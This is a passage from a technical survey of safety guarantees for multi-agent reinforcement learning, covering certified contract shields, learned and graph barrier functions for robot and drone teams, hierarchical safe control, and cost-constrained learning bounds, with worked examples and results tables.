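4. Compute the winning region much as for a central shield. A state may remain only if no promise is broken in it and every agent can have a non-empty list of actions $R_i$ such that every combination of choices leads to a remaining state:
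$$\mathrm{Post}(x,a) \subseteq W \quad \text{for every } a \in R_1 \times \cdots \times R_n.$$
The result is the largest region with this property, a greatest fixed point.
5. In each state of the region, pick one such set of lists, preferring those with the most actions, and give each agent its own list.

A contract is certified if it passes the check in step 1 and the starting state lies in the winning region. By the soundness theorem, if a contract is certified and all agents always choose from their lists, no promise is ever broken and the team constraint holds on every run the model allows. The proof is an induction over time, like Rushby's, and follows the argument for a central shield.

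The promises can safely depend on each other in a circle because a single computation establishes them all together. However, that computation has to cover the states of the whole team, which the ordered rule avoids. One safe joint action is enough to give every agent a list with one action, so the winning region is the same as that of a central shield for the same promises. Contract shielding therefore removes the need for central control during operation, but computing the shield in advance remains as hard as before.

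Contracts give control over which safe behaviour the team gives up. In the two-action example, suppose the agents promise only the team constraint, never to produce (1,1). The computation can let agent 1 choose freely and restrict agent 2 to 0, or do the reverse. Both options have three list entries in total, so a fixed tie-breaking rule chooses between them regardless of reward. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, the computation takes the first option, which keeps the team's best pair available.

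Adalat and colleagues collect certified contracts in a library. A second theorem shows that if at least one contract's lists always include the actions that some best safe policy takes, the best policy available under the library earns as much reward as that policy. The theorem assumes that the policy involves no randomness, which does not lower the reward agents can earn when they share a reward and observe the full state. But it does not show that the library contains such a contract, and an engineer would have to know the best policy to write one deliberately.

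### Holding the doors

In the benchmark Pressure Plate, a runner has to pass through two doors to reach a goal. Each door stays open only while another agent, its holder, stands on a plate. The team constraint requires that, until someone reaches the goal, a runner in or beyond a door always has a way back.

If the holders may step off their plates at any time, the runner could be trapped behind a closed door. Adalat and colleagues found that no ordinary separate shields satisfy this constraint, so for comparison they used a stricter rule that keeps the runner out of both doorways and the areas behind them. Under the certified contract, each holder promises not to leave its plate before the team reaches the goal, and the runner promises to satisfy the team constraint. The runner's list can then include stepping through a door that a holder keeps open.

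This contract does not need circular reasoning, because a holder can stay on its plate whatever the runner does. An ordered proof could start with the holders and end with the runner. The warehouse queue is a better test of the circular method, because each robot's promise there is about the outcome of a joint move, and the robots' lists have to be compatible in the same step.

### Learning which contract to use

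Several contracts may be safe while allowing very different rewards. Adalat and colleagues let a bandit algorithm choose among them, a method for repeatedly picking from options whose payoffs are unknown. The team trains under one certified contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the algorithm records the average reward. After trying every contract once, it selects the one with the highest value of

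$$\frac{S_C}{N_C} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log\!\big(1 + \max(1, \sum_{C'} N_{C'})\big)}{N_C}},$$

where $N_C$ counts the blocks under contract $C$ and $S_C$ adds up their rewards. The first term favours contracts that have paid well. The second, weighted by $\beta$, favours those with little recent data. Both $N_C$ and $S_C$ shrink by 5% with every block, so a result from 20 blocks ago counts only about 36% as much as a new one. This matters because the agents keep learning, and a contract that paid badly early on may suit them later.

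The team changes contracts only between episodes. Suppose one contract holds agent 2 to 0 and another holds agent 1 to 0. If the agents switched at different moments, each could briefly have the free list, and together they could choose (1,1). Even a simultaneous switch could be dangerous, for example if the runner in Pressure Plate were already beyond a door when the promise to hold it open lapsed. Adalat and colleagues prove that training is safe throughout if every episode uses a single certified contract and starts from a state that its certificate covers. The agents have to agree between blocks on which contract to use, but they don't need to communicate about it during an episode. The algorithm is not guaranteed to settle on the best contract.

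### Six small environments

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithmic variants in six environments, with three training runs of a million steps for each setting. The table gives the number of contracts they examined and certified.

| Environment | Learning agents | Team constraint | Examined | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 2 | every gap stays safe | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | 2 | reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 |
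| Flatland (trains) | 2 | no train gets stuck in deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | no failed attempt to pick up food | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | the runner can always get back | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | 2 | unloaded robots clear the queue | 1,369 | 16 |

In every environment where ordinary separate shields were possible, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields, and nearly as much as a shielded team under central control. The other three environments, Connector, Pressure Plate and RWARE, had no workable separate shields. Training with contracts took about an hour or less per run, about as long as training with ordinary shields.

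None of the 15 variants in this comparison uses the lists of Melcer and colleagues, which are less restrictive than the ordinary shields tested. Those shields permitted an action only if it was safe whatever the teammates did. The training times also exclude building the library, the step that becomes much harder as the team grows.

### Who finds the promises?

Brorholt and colleagues wrote their promises by hand and say that finding them "is an art", although the natural choice worked in both case studies. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) write in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that designing contracts is much harder than using given ones, especially when the reasoning is circular.

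The search of Adalat and colleagues automates part of the work. It combines short formulas from a vocabulary that somebody has to supply, and much of that vocabulary already describes cooperation. For instance, the trains' vocabulary includes a statement that one train has yielded properly to another. In Pressure Plate, the search had only two candidates, so the engineers had done nearly all the work beforehand.

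*Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) gives an algorithm that computes contracts for teams of two. In its factory example, robot 1 must keep collecting material from a cell that robot 2 also uses, and it cannot if robot 2 stays there forever. The algorithm therefore requires that robot 2 always leaves the cell eventually. It then plans for robot 2 under this requirement, which may create new requirements for robot 1, and repeats until the requirements on both robots are compatible. The algorithm always terminates, and it finds a contract whenever the two robots can achieve both goals together.

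These promises include the word "eventually", which caused the deadlock in Rushby's example. Anand and colleagues avoid the deadlock by requiring that each robot can keep its promise without the other's help. A robot may rely on the other's promise only to complete its own task. Neither of Rushby's programs would meet this requirement, because each keeps its promise only after the other has moved. The computing time is polynomial in the size of the game graph, but the graph contains every combination of the two robots' positions.

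When most of a design is fixed, an algorithm can work out the missing promise. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) gives a method for doing this with a common class of temporal formulas. In its emergency-braking example, a vehicle follows the commanded speed to within 0.5 metres per second and must stay at least 1 metre from an obstacle over the next second. The missing controller can ensure this by commanding a speed no higher than the current distance in metres minus 1.5, which is 3.5 metres per second when the obstacle is 5 metres away. To remain sound, the method may return a stricter promise than necessary. *Contract-Based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) extends contracts to requirements that a team can meet to varying degrees.

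### Can each agent tell what it may do?

An agent can use a certified list only if it can work out which list applies. Adalat and colleagues state as a separate condition that each agent must be able to determine its list from the name of the current contract and its own past observations. Certification does not check this condition. In training, the agents receive enough extra information to recover their lists, so anyone who moves them to real robots has to make sure that the robots' sensors provide that information.

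The warehouse aisle with four cells shows how this can fail. Robot B may enter when A is in cell 4 but not when A is in cell 2. If B cannot see into the aisle and A may enter at any time, B can never determine whether it may enter. A stricter contract, in which A promises to enter in the first step, solves the problem. A then reaches cell 4 in the fourth step, so B can count steps and enter in the fifth.

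Yang and Yoshida demonstrate the same idea with two robots on a small grid whose observations never change, so no shield that depends only on the current observation can guide them past each other. They instead specify a sequence of three safe arrangements that takes both robots to their targets, and each robot's shield tracks its place in the sequence. A model checker confirms that the robots can neither collide nor run out of permitted moves.

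### Broken promises and larger teams

If an agent breaks its promise, the form of the contract determines how much of the proof still holds. Suppose car 5's brakes fail in an ordered platoon. The proofs for cars 1 to 4 don't rely on car 5's promise, so they still hold as far as the model covers car 5's movements. The proofs for the cars ahead of it no longer hold. In contract shielding, the soundness theorem assumes that every agent chooses from its list at every step, so after a single violation it no longer provides a guarantee for any agent.

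The two methods also differ in the size of team they can handle. Brorholt and colleagues shielded ten cars with speeds from −10 to 20 metres per second and gaps up to 200 metres. Adalat and colleagues' platoon has three cars, with speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps up to 20, because their computation covers the whole team at once. Both methods need a finite model. For contract shielding, the model must keep every successor state that could affect a promise, and it must preserve the truth of every statement the promises use. Real cars' speeds and positions vary continuously, so an engineer would have to show that the finite model leaves out no dangerous movement.

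## Barrier functions for teams of robots and vehicles

Barrier functions work directly with continuous positions and speeds, so they need no finite model. A barrier function $h$ assigns each state a number that measures its safety margin, and a rule limits how fast this number may fall. The rule gets stricter as the margin shrinks.

### Three conditions

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, give three conditions that a barrier function and a policy must meet together. With a rate constant $\alpha > 0$, the simplest version is:

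- **Start.** $h \ge 0$ in every state where the system may start.
- **Danger.** $h < 0$ in every dangerous state.
- **Rate.** Wherever $h \ge 0$, the policy ensures that $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$, where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ over time.

Suppose that $h$ starts above zero. As long as the rate condition holds,

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t} > 0,$$

so $h$ may approach zero but never gets there. Every dangerous state has a negative $h$, so the system never enters one. The region where $h \ge 0$ plays the same role as the winning region of a shield, so it too has to leave out states in which a collision is unavoidable.

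### Two robots on a line

Robots A and B face each other on a line, 3 metres apart, and must stay at least 1 metre apart. Let $h$ be the gap minus 1 metre, so $h = 2$ metres. With $\alpha$ = 1 per second, $h$ may fall at a rate of at most $\alpha h$, so the robots' combined approach speed is limited to 2 metres per second. When the gap is 2 metres, the limit is 1 metre per second. If the robots always approach at the limit, they are 1.74 metres apart after one second and 1.10 metres after three, and they never reach the 1-metre minimum.

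The limit applies to the sum of two speeds, and each robot controls only its own. The usual solution is to halve the responsibility. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the speeds at which the robots approach each other, the rules are

$$v_A \le \tfrac12 \alpha h, \qquad v_B \le \tfrac12 \alpha h.$$

Each robot may then drive at 1 metre per second, and adding the two rules gives the rate condition. If B drives at the full 2 metres per second while A drives at 1, the gap shrinks at 3 metres per second and the condition fails. At these speeds, the robots would reach the minimum gap after two thirds of a second.

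A failed rate condition does not always lead to a collision. If each robot used the full limit but kept adjusting its speed to the gap, $h$ would fall at a rate of $2h$, as if $\alpha$ were 2. The robots would still never collide if they could change speed instantly.

Halving also restricts the robots more than necessary. If B stands still, A could safely drive at 2 metres per second, but its rule allows only 1. Separate speed limits, like separate lists of permitted actions, exclude some safe joint behaviour. The split also works only between teammates. A robot approaching a wall or a machine outside the team has to take full responsibility for avoiding a collision, because neither follows the team's rule.

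Vehicles that cannot change speed at once need a different $h$. Suppose that A and B are 3 metres apart and closing at 4 metres per second, and that each can brake at 1 metre per second squared. They need 4 metres to stop and have only 2. The gap is still large, but a violation is already unavoidable, so $h$ has to take speed into account. A formula for robots of this kind is

$$h = \sqrt{4a\,(\text{gap} - 1)} - \text{closing speed},$$

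where $a$ is the braking power of each robot. At a gap of 3 metres, $h$ is positive only below a closing speed of 2.83 metres per second.

### Learning the barrier from data

Engineers know barrier functions for pairs of simple machines. For drones with complicated dynamics and many neighbours, they are hard to find by hand, so researchers learn them with neural networks instead. Qin and colleagues were the first to learn barrier functions and policies together for a team whose members act on local information.

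In Qin and colleagues' method, agent $i$ has a function $h_i$ of its own state and its observation of nearby agents. During training, all the agents run in one simulation, and the algorithm measures how much $h_i$ changes over a short time step, including the effect of the neighbours' motion. Qin and colleagues describe the result as a contract among agents, although its terms are never written explicitly. The proof isn't circular, because each condition on the rate of change of $h_i$ concerns the agents' joint motion at a single instant, and all the policies together determine that motion.

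The training loss turns each condition into a penalty:

| Sampled state | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Possible starting state | $\max(0,\ \gamma - h_i)$ |
| Dangerous state | $\max(0,\ \gamma + h_i)$ |
| State with $h_i \ge 0$ | $\max(0,\ \gamma - \dot h_i - \alpha h_i)$ |

The margin $\gamma$ was 0.01. If the total penalty is zero, every sampled state meets its condition by at least this margin. Another term keeps the policy close to a simple controller that steers towards the goal. Qin and colleagues trained the policy with eight agents and tested it with up to 1,024. Collisions were rare but did occur, mainly because the conditions can fail in states outside the training samples.

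### One barrier for teams of any size

Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, put this approach on a firmer theoretical footing. A graph control barrier function is a single function that every robot applies to itself and its neighbours within a sensing radius $R$. The theorem says that no collision ever occurs, whatever the number of robots, if the following assumptions hold:

- The robots start with $h \ge 0$ for every one of them.
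- If $h \ge 0$ for every robot, no robot is in a collision.
- Every robot satisfies the rate condition at all times, with controls its motors can deliver.
- A neighbour at distance $R$ has no influence on $h$, and its influence grows smoothly as it comes closer. Otherwise $h$ could jump below zero when a new neighbour appears.

The theorem covers any team size because only a limited number of robots fit within distance $R$ of another without colliding. Any local situation that a robot faces in a team of a thousand can therefore also occur in a smaller team, provided that team has enough robots. In the experiments, $R$ was 0.5 and robots had to stay 0.1 apart, so more than 80 neighbours fit within range on a flat floor. Training used eight robots. The theorem would extend a valid barrier function to a thousand robots, but training with eight cannot show that the function is valid in a dense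 crowd.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in simulation and record what each robot observes.
2. Label a robot's situation as unsafe if it is in a collision, and as safe if the current policy keeps it out of collisions for the next $T$ steps. Leave all other situations unlabelled, because a robot that is moving too fast may be about to crash.
3. Let a simple controller propose a control $u_i^{\text{nom}}$ that takes each robot towards its goal. Then find the joint control that changes these proposals as little as possible while satisfying every robot's rate condition:
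$$\min_u \sum_i \lVert u_i - u_i^{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h_i \ge -\alpha h_i \ \text{ for all } i.$$
4. Adjust the barrier network to reduce violations of the conditions, and adjust the policy network to imitate the control from step 3.

The optimisation in step 3 needs information about the whole team, so it runs only during training. Afterwards, each robot runs the policy network on its own observations. An earlier version imitated the goal-seeking proposals directly, which made safety conflict with progress towards the goal. In the new version, whenever the optimisation has a solution, the policy is trained to imitate a control that already satisfies the current barrier's rate conditions.

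Most tasks used $T = 32$, about one second of simulated time. With $T = 4$, the safety rate dropped because some situations were labeled safe when a collision was already unavoidable. The rate constant mattered only at extreme values. At $\alpha = 0.01$, fewer robots reached their goals, and at $\alpha = 100$, more collided because they braked too late.

### Simulated swarms and real drones

Zhang and colleagues count a robot as successful if it reaches its goal without colliding. With 128 obstacles, more than 98% of robots succeeded in teams of 256 and of 1,024. When the researchers added robots to a fixed area, making it far more crowded, the safety rate with over a thousand robots was above 80% across the tasks, so up to about 200 robots could still have collided.

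Hand-written barrier functions with halved responsibility were about as safe as GCBF+ at $\alpha = 0.1$, but far fewer of their robots reached their goals. In another method, each robot planned ahead assuming its neighbours would keep their current speed. This method led to more collisions, especially where robots could change speed instantly. GCBF+ robots don't know each other's next move either, but they have trained with teammates that follow the same policy. Their safety therefore depends on their teammates continuing to follow it.

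The researchers also flew hand-sized Crazyflie drones. Up to eight of them started in a circle and swapped places with the drone opposite. Six drones repeated the swap 32 times without a collision, and eight more times among large obstacles. In other flights, the drones avoided an obstacle that a person moved at random and landed on moving ground robots.

These flights show that the method can work outside a simulator, but 32 trials without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 9% per trial. The drones also relied on a laptop to compute their controls 50 times a second and on software that simulated their obstacle sensors from known positions.

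### A learned barrier is only a candidate

A training loss of zero shows that the conditions hold in the sampled states, but a barrier function has to satisfy them in every state. Until someone has checked that it does, a learned $h$ is only a candidate, and the theorem does not apply to the team that uses it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not check this and that doing so would be difficult, if not impossible, for their networks.

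Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, checked learned barriers for a platoon of cars. They used Marabou, a program that either proves a property of a neural network for all inputs in a given range or finds a counterexample. Whenever Marabou found a state that broke a condition, they added that state and 20 slight variations of it to the training data, retrained and checked again. The process ends when Marabou finds no counterexample.

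Marabou checks a simplified model, in which time advances in steps of length $T$ and a neural network stands in for the cars' equations of motion. Zhou and colleagues therefore require the rate condition to hold with an extra margin of

$$\tfrac12\,T\,(L_h L_x + L_{\dot h})\,M_x + L_h\,\hat\epsilon.$$

The first term accounts for movement between time steps. It depends on how fast the state can change ($M_x$) and on how sensitive $h$, its rate of change and the motion are to changes in the state (the constants $L$). The second term accounts for the error of the neural model, where $\hat\epsilon$ is the largest error found on a grid of states, so the proof also relies on the error being no larger between grid points.

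Training and checking took about 37 minutes for three following cars and two hours for six, but timed out with 30 cars. Zhou and colleagues reused the three-car result for platoons of 30 and 300 without further training or checking, on the grounds that each car has the same kind of neighbourhood in a long platoon as in a short one.

The idea is reasonable, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. The theorem requires each car in the new platoon to map to a different car in the old one, which is impossible when the new platoon has 300 cars and the old one has three. The safety part can probably be repaired, since each car's condition involves only its neighbours. A repaired proof would have to show that Marabou has checked every local situation that can arise in the long platoon.

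### When the rules conflict

A robot with several neighbours has to obey several distance rules at once. If all the robots can stop instantly, they can always satisfy every rule by standing still, but for vehicles that need time to brake, the rules can contradict each other.

Suppose three cars drive in a row, 3 metres apart, with a minimum gap of 1 metre. The rear car drives at 6 metres per second, the middle car at 4 and the front car at 2. For machines that control their acceleration, engineers often take $h = \dot h_0 + \alpha_0 h_0$, where $h_0$ is the gap minus the minimum. With both rate constants at 1 per second, the rate condition for each pair becomes

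$$a_{\text{ahead}} - a_{\text{behind}} \ \ge\ 2 \times \text{closing speed} - h_0 \ =\ 2\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

If each car takes half the responsibility, the middle car must brake at 1 metre per second squared or more to protect the gap ahead. It must also accelerate by at least as much to protect the gap behind, so no control satisfies both rules.

A central controller could solve this by keeping the middle car at constant speed while the front car accelerates and the rear car brakes, both at 2 metres per second squared. If the cars can manage only 1.5, even a central controller has no solution. The cars could still avoid a violation, because with the middle car at constant speed and the other two accelerating and braking as hard as they can, both gaps would stop shrinking at 1.67 metres. The formula is therefore not a valid barrier function for these cars, because in some states with $h \ge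 0$ they cannot satisfy the rate conditions.

One remedy is for a robot to brake as hard as it can whenever its rules conflict. When Zhang and colleagues tested this with hand-written barriers, nearly all robots stayed safe, but few reached their goals.

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) tries to prevent conflicts between safety constraints by training robots to avoid close encounters with more than one other robot at a time. If several do come close, the method deals with the most urgent pair first, and a safety filter corrects the robots' controls. The theory behind the filter is strongest for pairs, so safety when several robots meet depends partly on how well they have learned to avoid such encounters.

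### Safe but stuck

Even compatible rules may keep robots from reaching their goals. If A and B on their line each want to get past the other, they approach until they are almost 1 metre apart and stay there. The barrier function prevents a collision, but it also stops both robots from ever reaching their goals.

Such deadlocks probably explain why fewer GCBF+ robots reached their goals as the floor became more crowded. The simple controller that proposes their movements steers them towards their goals and cannot plan a detour. Robots trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a penalty for collisions and a reward for arriving, reached their goals almost every time but collided much more often.

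DGPPO (2025) removes the need for a goal-seeking controller. It learns a graph barrier function and a policy together by reinforcement learning, using simulated time steps instead of known equations of motion. The policy can therefore learn detours that a simple controller would never produce. But the barrier function is again a learned candidate, so DGPPO has no formal safety guarantee.

### Planning above the barrier

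Hierarchical methods use one layer to choose what each agent does and another to carry it out safely. In *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025), a learned upper layer chooses a skill, meaning a short manoeuvre, for each vehicle. A lower layer carries it out by solving a small optimisation problem at every time step, with the barrier conditions as constraints. The method learns the settings of this problem, but the safety rules remain explicit formulas.

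The researchers tested HMARL-CBF in five simulated traffic scenes. The table shows the share of vehicles that reached their destination without crashing or leaving the road. The HMARL-CBF column covers four variants of the method. The last column shows results for a variant that kept its barrier constraints but chose skills at random.

| Scene | Vehicles in training | Best of four other methods | HMARL-CBF | Random skills |
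|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 15 | 48% | 99% | 94% |
| Intersection | 30 | 73% | 93–97% | 86% |
| Roundabout | 30 | 85% | 98–99% | 68% |
| Bottleneck | 25 | 75% | 99% | 65% |
| Tollgate | 40 | 11% | 98–99% | 91% |

Both layers contribute to the success rate. Choosing skills at random made little difference at the tollgate but eliminated about a third of the successes at the roundabout and the bottleneck. When the researchers replaced the lower layer with a controller that had no barriers, success fell to 14% at the intersection and to zero everywhere else. Higher collision penalties did not help the other methods catch up. In the bottleneck scene, the best of them reached 75% success with the original penalty and 66% with one ten times as large.

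Ahmad and colleagues also present a theorem that the vehicles are safe if their controls satisfy the barrier constraints. The theorem doesn't guarantee that controls satisfying all the constraints exist, so it doesn't resolve conflicts like that of the car in the middle.

### Constraint-manifold control

The newest of these methods, from *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (June 2026), replaces the optimisation problem with a direct calculation. A learned planner gives each robot a nearby target every eight time steps, and a fixed controller steers the robot towards it without breaking the distance rules. Because the controller does not learn, the same safety rules apply from the first step of training.

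For each of its three nearest neighbours or obstacles, a robot computes a margin

$$m = \text{distance}^2 - (\text{minimum distance} + \delta)^2,$$

where $\delta$ grows with the braking distance. (The paper uses the opposite sign, so that negative values are safe.) The controller pairs each margin with an auxiliary variable $\mu$, which follows

$$\dot\mu = k(\mu)\,w, \qquad k(0) = 0.$$

The controller chooses $w$ within limits. The rate of change of $\mu$ approaches zero as $\mu$ does, so a positive $\mu$ stays positive. If the controller keeps the margin $m$ equal to $\mu$, the margin also stays positive. The constraint manifold is the set of combinations of robot states and auxiliary variables for which $m = \mu$.

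At each step, the controller removes the part of the desired movement that would break the equality, which takes one matrix calculation. Training took about 9 hours, compared with an estimated 137 hours if a barrier-based optimisation problem were solved at every step.

The safety theorem for the team has demanding assumptions:

- Each robot starts on its constraint manifold and knows the positions and velocities of all relevant neighbours.
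- A robot's controls affect only its own motion, and two robots that meet apply the same distance rule.
- A control that satisfies the equations always exists within the limits of the motors.
- The number of rules at their limit never exceeds the number of independent controls, which is two for a robot on a flat floor.

The last two assumptions exclude the hardest conflicts, such as a robot hemmed in by three others at the minimum distance. The proof also has a gap for robots that control their acceleration. The controller has to cancel the effect of the neighbours' motion on the margin. Since $\delta$ depends on the closing speed, this effect includes the neighbours' current accelerations, but the assumptions give a robot only its neighbours' positions and velocities.

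In the experiments, fewer than 2% of robots broke a safety rule. The paper attributes these violations to finite time steps, neighbours beyond the nearest three, too many rules at their limit at once, and inexact observations. The table compares the full method with the same controller steering straight for the goal. "Safe" is the share of robots without a violation, and "successful" is the share that also reached their goals.

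| Task | Safe, no planner | Successful, no planner | Safe, with planner | Successful, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 97.6% | 49.2% | 99.8% | 87.3% |
| Reach assigned goals | 98.8% | 71.0% | 99.7% | 71.9% |
| Form a line | 96.9% | 48.2% | 99.7% | 85.8% |
| Reach assigned goals with bicycle-like steering | 97.2% | 54.7% | 98.6% | 64.7% |
| Simple drone model | 99.6% | 42.9% | 99.8% | 93.7% |
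| Realistic drone model | 98.6% | 94.9% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Robots often got stuck or took poor routes without the planner. Adding it more than doubled the success rate for the simple drones, and a planner trained with three robots still worked with up to 21. But it raised the success rate by only one percentage point on the flat floor when each robot had its own assigned goal. In that case, more than a quarter of the robots failed to reach their goals, though almost all stayed safe.

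## When teammates learn, change, fail or are attacked

Almost every guarantee for a team depends on a description of the teammates, such as a policy they follow, a list they choose from or a promise they keep. That description can become inaccurate if teammates keep learning, an operator replaces them, their brakes fail, or an attacker disturbs what they observe.

### When a teammate learns

Non-stationarity is the change in one agent's environment caused by the other agents' learning. If robot A treats its teammate B as part of the environment, the probability that A's action $a_A$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

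$$P_A(s' \mid s, a_A) = \sum_{a_B} \pi_B(a_B \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a_A, a_B).$$

The game's transition probabilities $P$ stay the same, but $P_A$ contains B's policy $\pi_B$, so it changes whenever B learns. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) traces the problem to limited observation, because an agent has to treat teammates it cannot observe as part of its environment.

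In the warehouse crossing example, A goes at once and B waits one step, and an engineer can prove that A never collides. But usually nobody is crossing when B waits, and the team reward has no penalty for collisions, so B will stop waiting if it keeps learning from reward alone. A's policy hasn't changed, but going at once now ends in a collision in about 2% of the episodes in which A has to cross. The proof was correct, but it only covered A paired with B's old policy.

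Checking every update helps only if each agent is tested with the versions of its teammates that it will run with. In the two-action example, suppose both agents currently choose 0 and come from different suppliers. Each supplier develops an update that makes its agent choose 1, tests it with the other agent's current version and finds no problem. If the operator then installs both updates, the team produces the unsafe pair (1,1). It is safer to install one update at a time and test each with the versions running at that point, much as MACPO trains one agent after another.

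### What survives an update

A guarantee survives an update if its proof never relied on the part that changed.

| Guarantee | After one agent's policy changes | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Shield or certified contract | still holds | every agent keeps choosing from its permitted actions |
| Explicit barrier constraints, enforced at every step | still holds | controls that satisfy all the constraints exist |
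| Learned barrier function | lapses | a new check that the policies satisfy the rate condition |
| Proof about fixed policies | lapses | a new proof |
| Cost budget met in training | may fail | a new measurement of the cost |
| Record of safe test runs | describes the old team | new tests |

Shields handle policy changes best because their proof covers every policy that takes only permitted actions. A team can also switch from one certified contract to another, but only between episodes. An agent's guarantee still holds after its teammates update if the agent is safe whatever they do, or if they still behave as the guarantee assumes.

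The guarantees in the first two rows hold only while the shield or filter stays in place, and an agent trained under one may come to depend on it. *SAGE* (2026) trains robots to carry objects together with a person, while a filter based on barrier functions corrects their unsafe proposals. In the deployment setting, the trained policy's proposals violated the safety condition at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.29 for a baseline, so the training helped, but the filter still had to correct many proposals.

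When a guarantee lapses, engineers may have to fall back on testing, which takes many simulated episodes. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) proposes a way to choose starting states for the tests. Some learning algorithms give each agent an estimate of the total reward to come. Teammates share one reward, so their estimates for the same state should roughly agree. If one agent's estimate is 100 and another's is 20, they may be coordinating poorly. The method runs a test only if the gap between the agents' estimates for the starting state exceeds a threshold, and computing the gap requires no simulation. In most configurations across four benchmark environments, the selected tests exposed more failures than random testing or genetic search alone.

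A failure in these experiments means an unusually low reward, so finding collisions that barely reduce the reward would require a separate safety check. The method also misses disagreements that arise later in an episode, and it finds no gap between agents that share the same wrong estimate. Because it picks suspicious cases, the share of them that fail does not estimate how often the team fails in normal use, which still has to be measured with random tests.

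### Limits on violations during learning

Theorists have tried to limit the total harm over the many updates that make up training. They usually track two totals over $T$ episodes: regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best solution in hindsight, and violation, which is the cost in excess of the budget. If both grow more slowly than $T$, their averages per episode tend to zero.

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they believe to be the first such bounds for a constrained Markov game. Their game has two opponents rather than teammates. Each moves through its own states, unaffected by the other, and must learn its transition probabilities from experience. A budget $b$ limits the sum of their costs. The algorithm combines optimistic estimates of the transitions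 with a price on excess cost, and its regret and violation are both of order

$$(|X|+|Y|)\,L\,\sqrt{T(|A|+|B|)},$$

where $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the players' numbers of states, $|A|$ and $|B|$ their numbers of actions, and $L$ is the number of steps in an episode.

For example, if each player has 100 states and 5 actions, an episode lasts 20 steps, and the unstated constant factor is 1, the bound is about $12{,}650\sqrt{T}$. Each player's cost is at most 1 per step, so an episode cannot cost more than 40. For the first 100,000 episodes, the bound is no better than this limit. The average excess it permits per episode falls to 1 only after 160 million episodes. Actual violations may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

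The measure of violation is also lenient. If $C_t$ is the cost of episode $t$, it is

$$\text{Violation}(T) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} (C_t - b)\Big),$$

so cautious episodes make up for harmful ones. If the budget is 1 and the cost alternates between 2 and 0, the violation never exceeds 1, although half of the episodes are over budget. Moreover, each player's cost depends only on its own state and action. That suits a shared limit on heat damage to drones, but not collisions, which depend on where both players are.

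*Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, 2025) allows costs that depend on the joint action. In a potential game, when one agent changes its policy alone, its gain or loss equals the change in a single function that is the same for all agents. A team with a shared reward is a potential game, with the team's expected reward as that function. In each of $T$ iterations, the algorithm solves the game with the current penalty on cost, to within an error $\varepsilon$, and then adjusts the penalty. It outputs one of the $T$ joint policies, drawn at random. The theorem shows that this policy's expected excess over the cost limit is at most of order $\varepsilon + 1/\sqrt{T}$. The excess counts as zero for any policy within the limit, so low costs in some iterations do not offset violations in others.

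This would be a much stronger guarantee, but the theorem is false as stated, and the crossing is a counterexample. With a budget of 0.5, the price updates eventually alternate between a team with an expected cost of 1 and a team with an expected cost of 0. About half of the iterations are therefore 0.5 over budget, and a joint policy drawn at random from all iterations has an expected excess of about 0.25, however long training lasts. Neither smaller price steps nor letting the robots observe the full state helps. The theorem's main assumption, that each agent can always bring the cost below the budget alone, holds here because a robot that waits forever never collides. The proof fails because it chooses a new comparison price for every iteration, while the inequality behind it holds only for one price used throughout. The average cost over all iterations does settle in the crossing example,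 but in that average cautious iterations again make up for harmful ones.

Feng and colleagues also describe an algorithm by Jordan, Barakat and He (2024) that keeps every policy it samples within the budget, provided the first one is. The data it needs grows as $\varepsilon^{-5}$, so halving the error $\varepsilon$ takes 32 times as much data.

### What a safe starting policy adds

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this kind of prior knowledge helps a single agent. A strictly safe policy keeps its expected cost below the limit by some margin.

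| Known before learning starts | Result |
|---|---|
| A strictly safe policy and its expected cost | with high probability, every policy used in learning keeps to the limit |
| A strictly safe policy, but not its cost | the same, after a cautious estimate of the cost |
| Neither | the total excess stays below a constant, however long learning lasts |

Suppose a robot's safe policy has an expected cost of 0.2, the budget is 0.5, and no policy can cost more than 1. The robot can then try an unknown policy in a random 37.5% of episodes and still meet its budget, because 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.5. Li and colleagues use the slack in the budget more efficiently by combining pessimistic estimates of cost with optimistic estimates of reward. They suggest that in driving, the safe policy could be a conservative rule-based controller.

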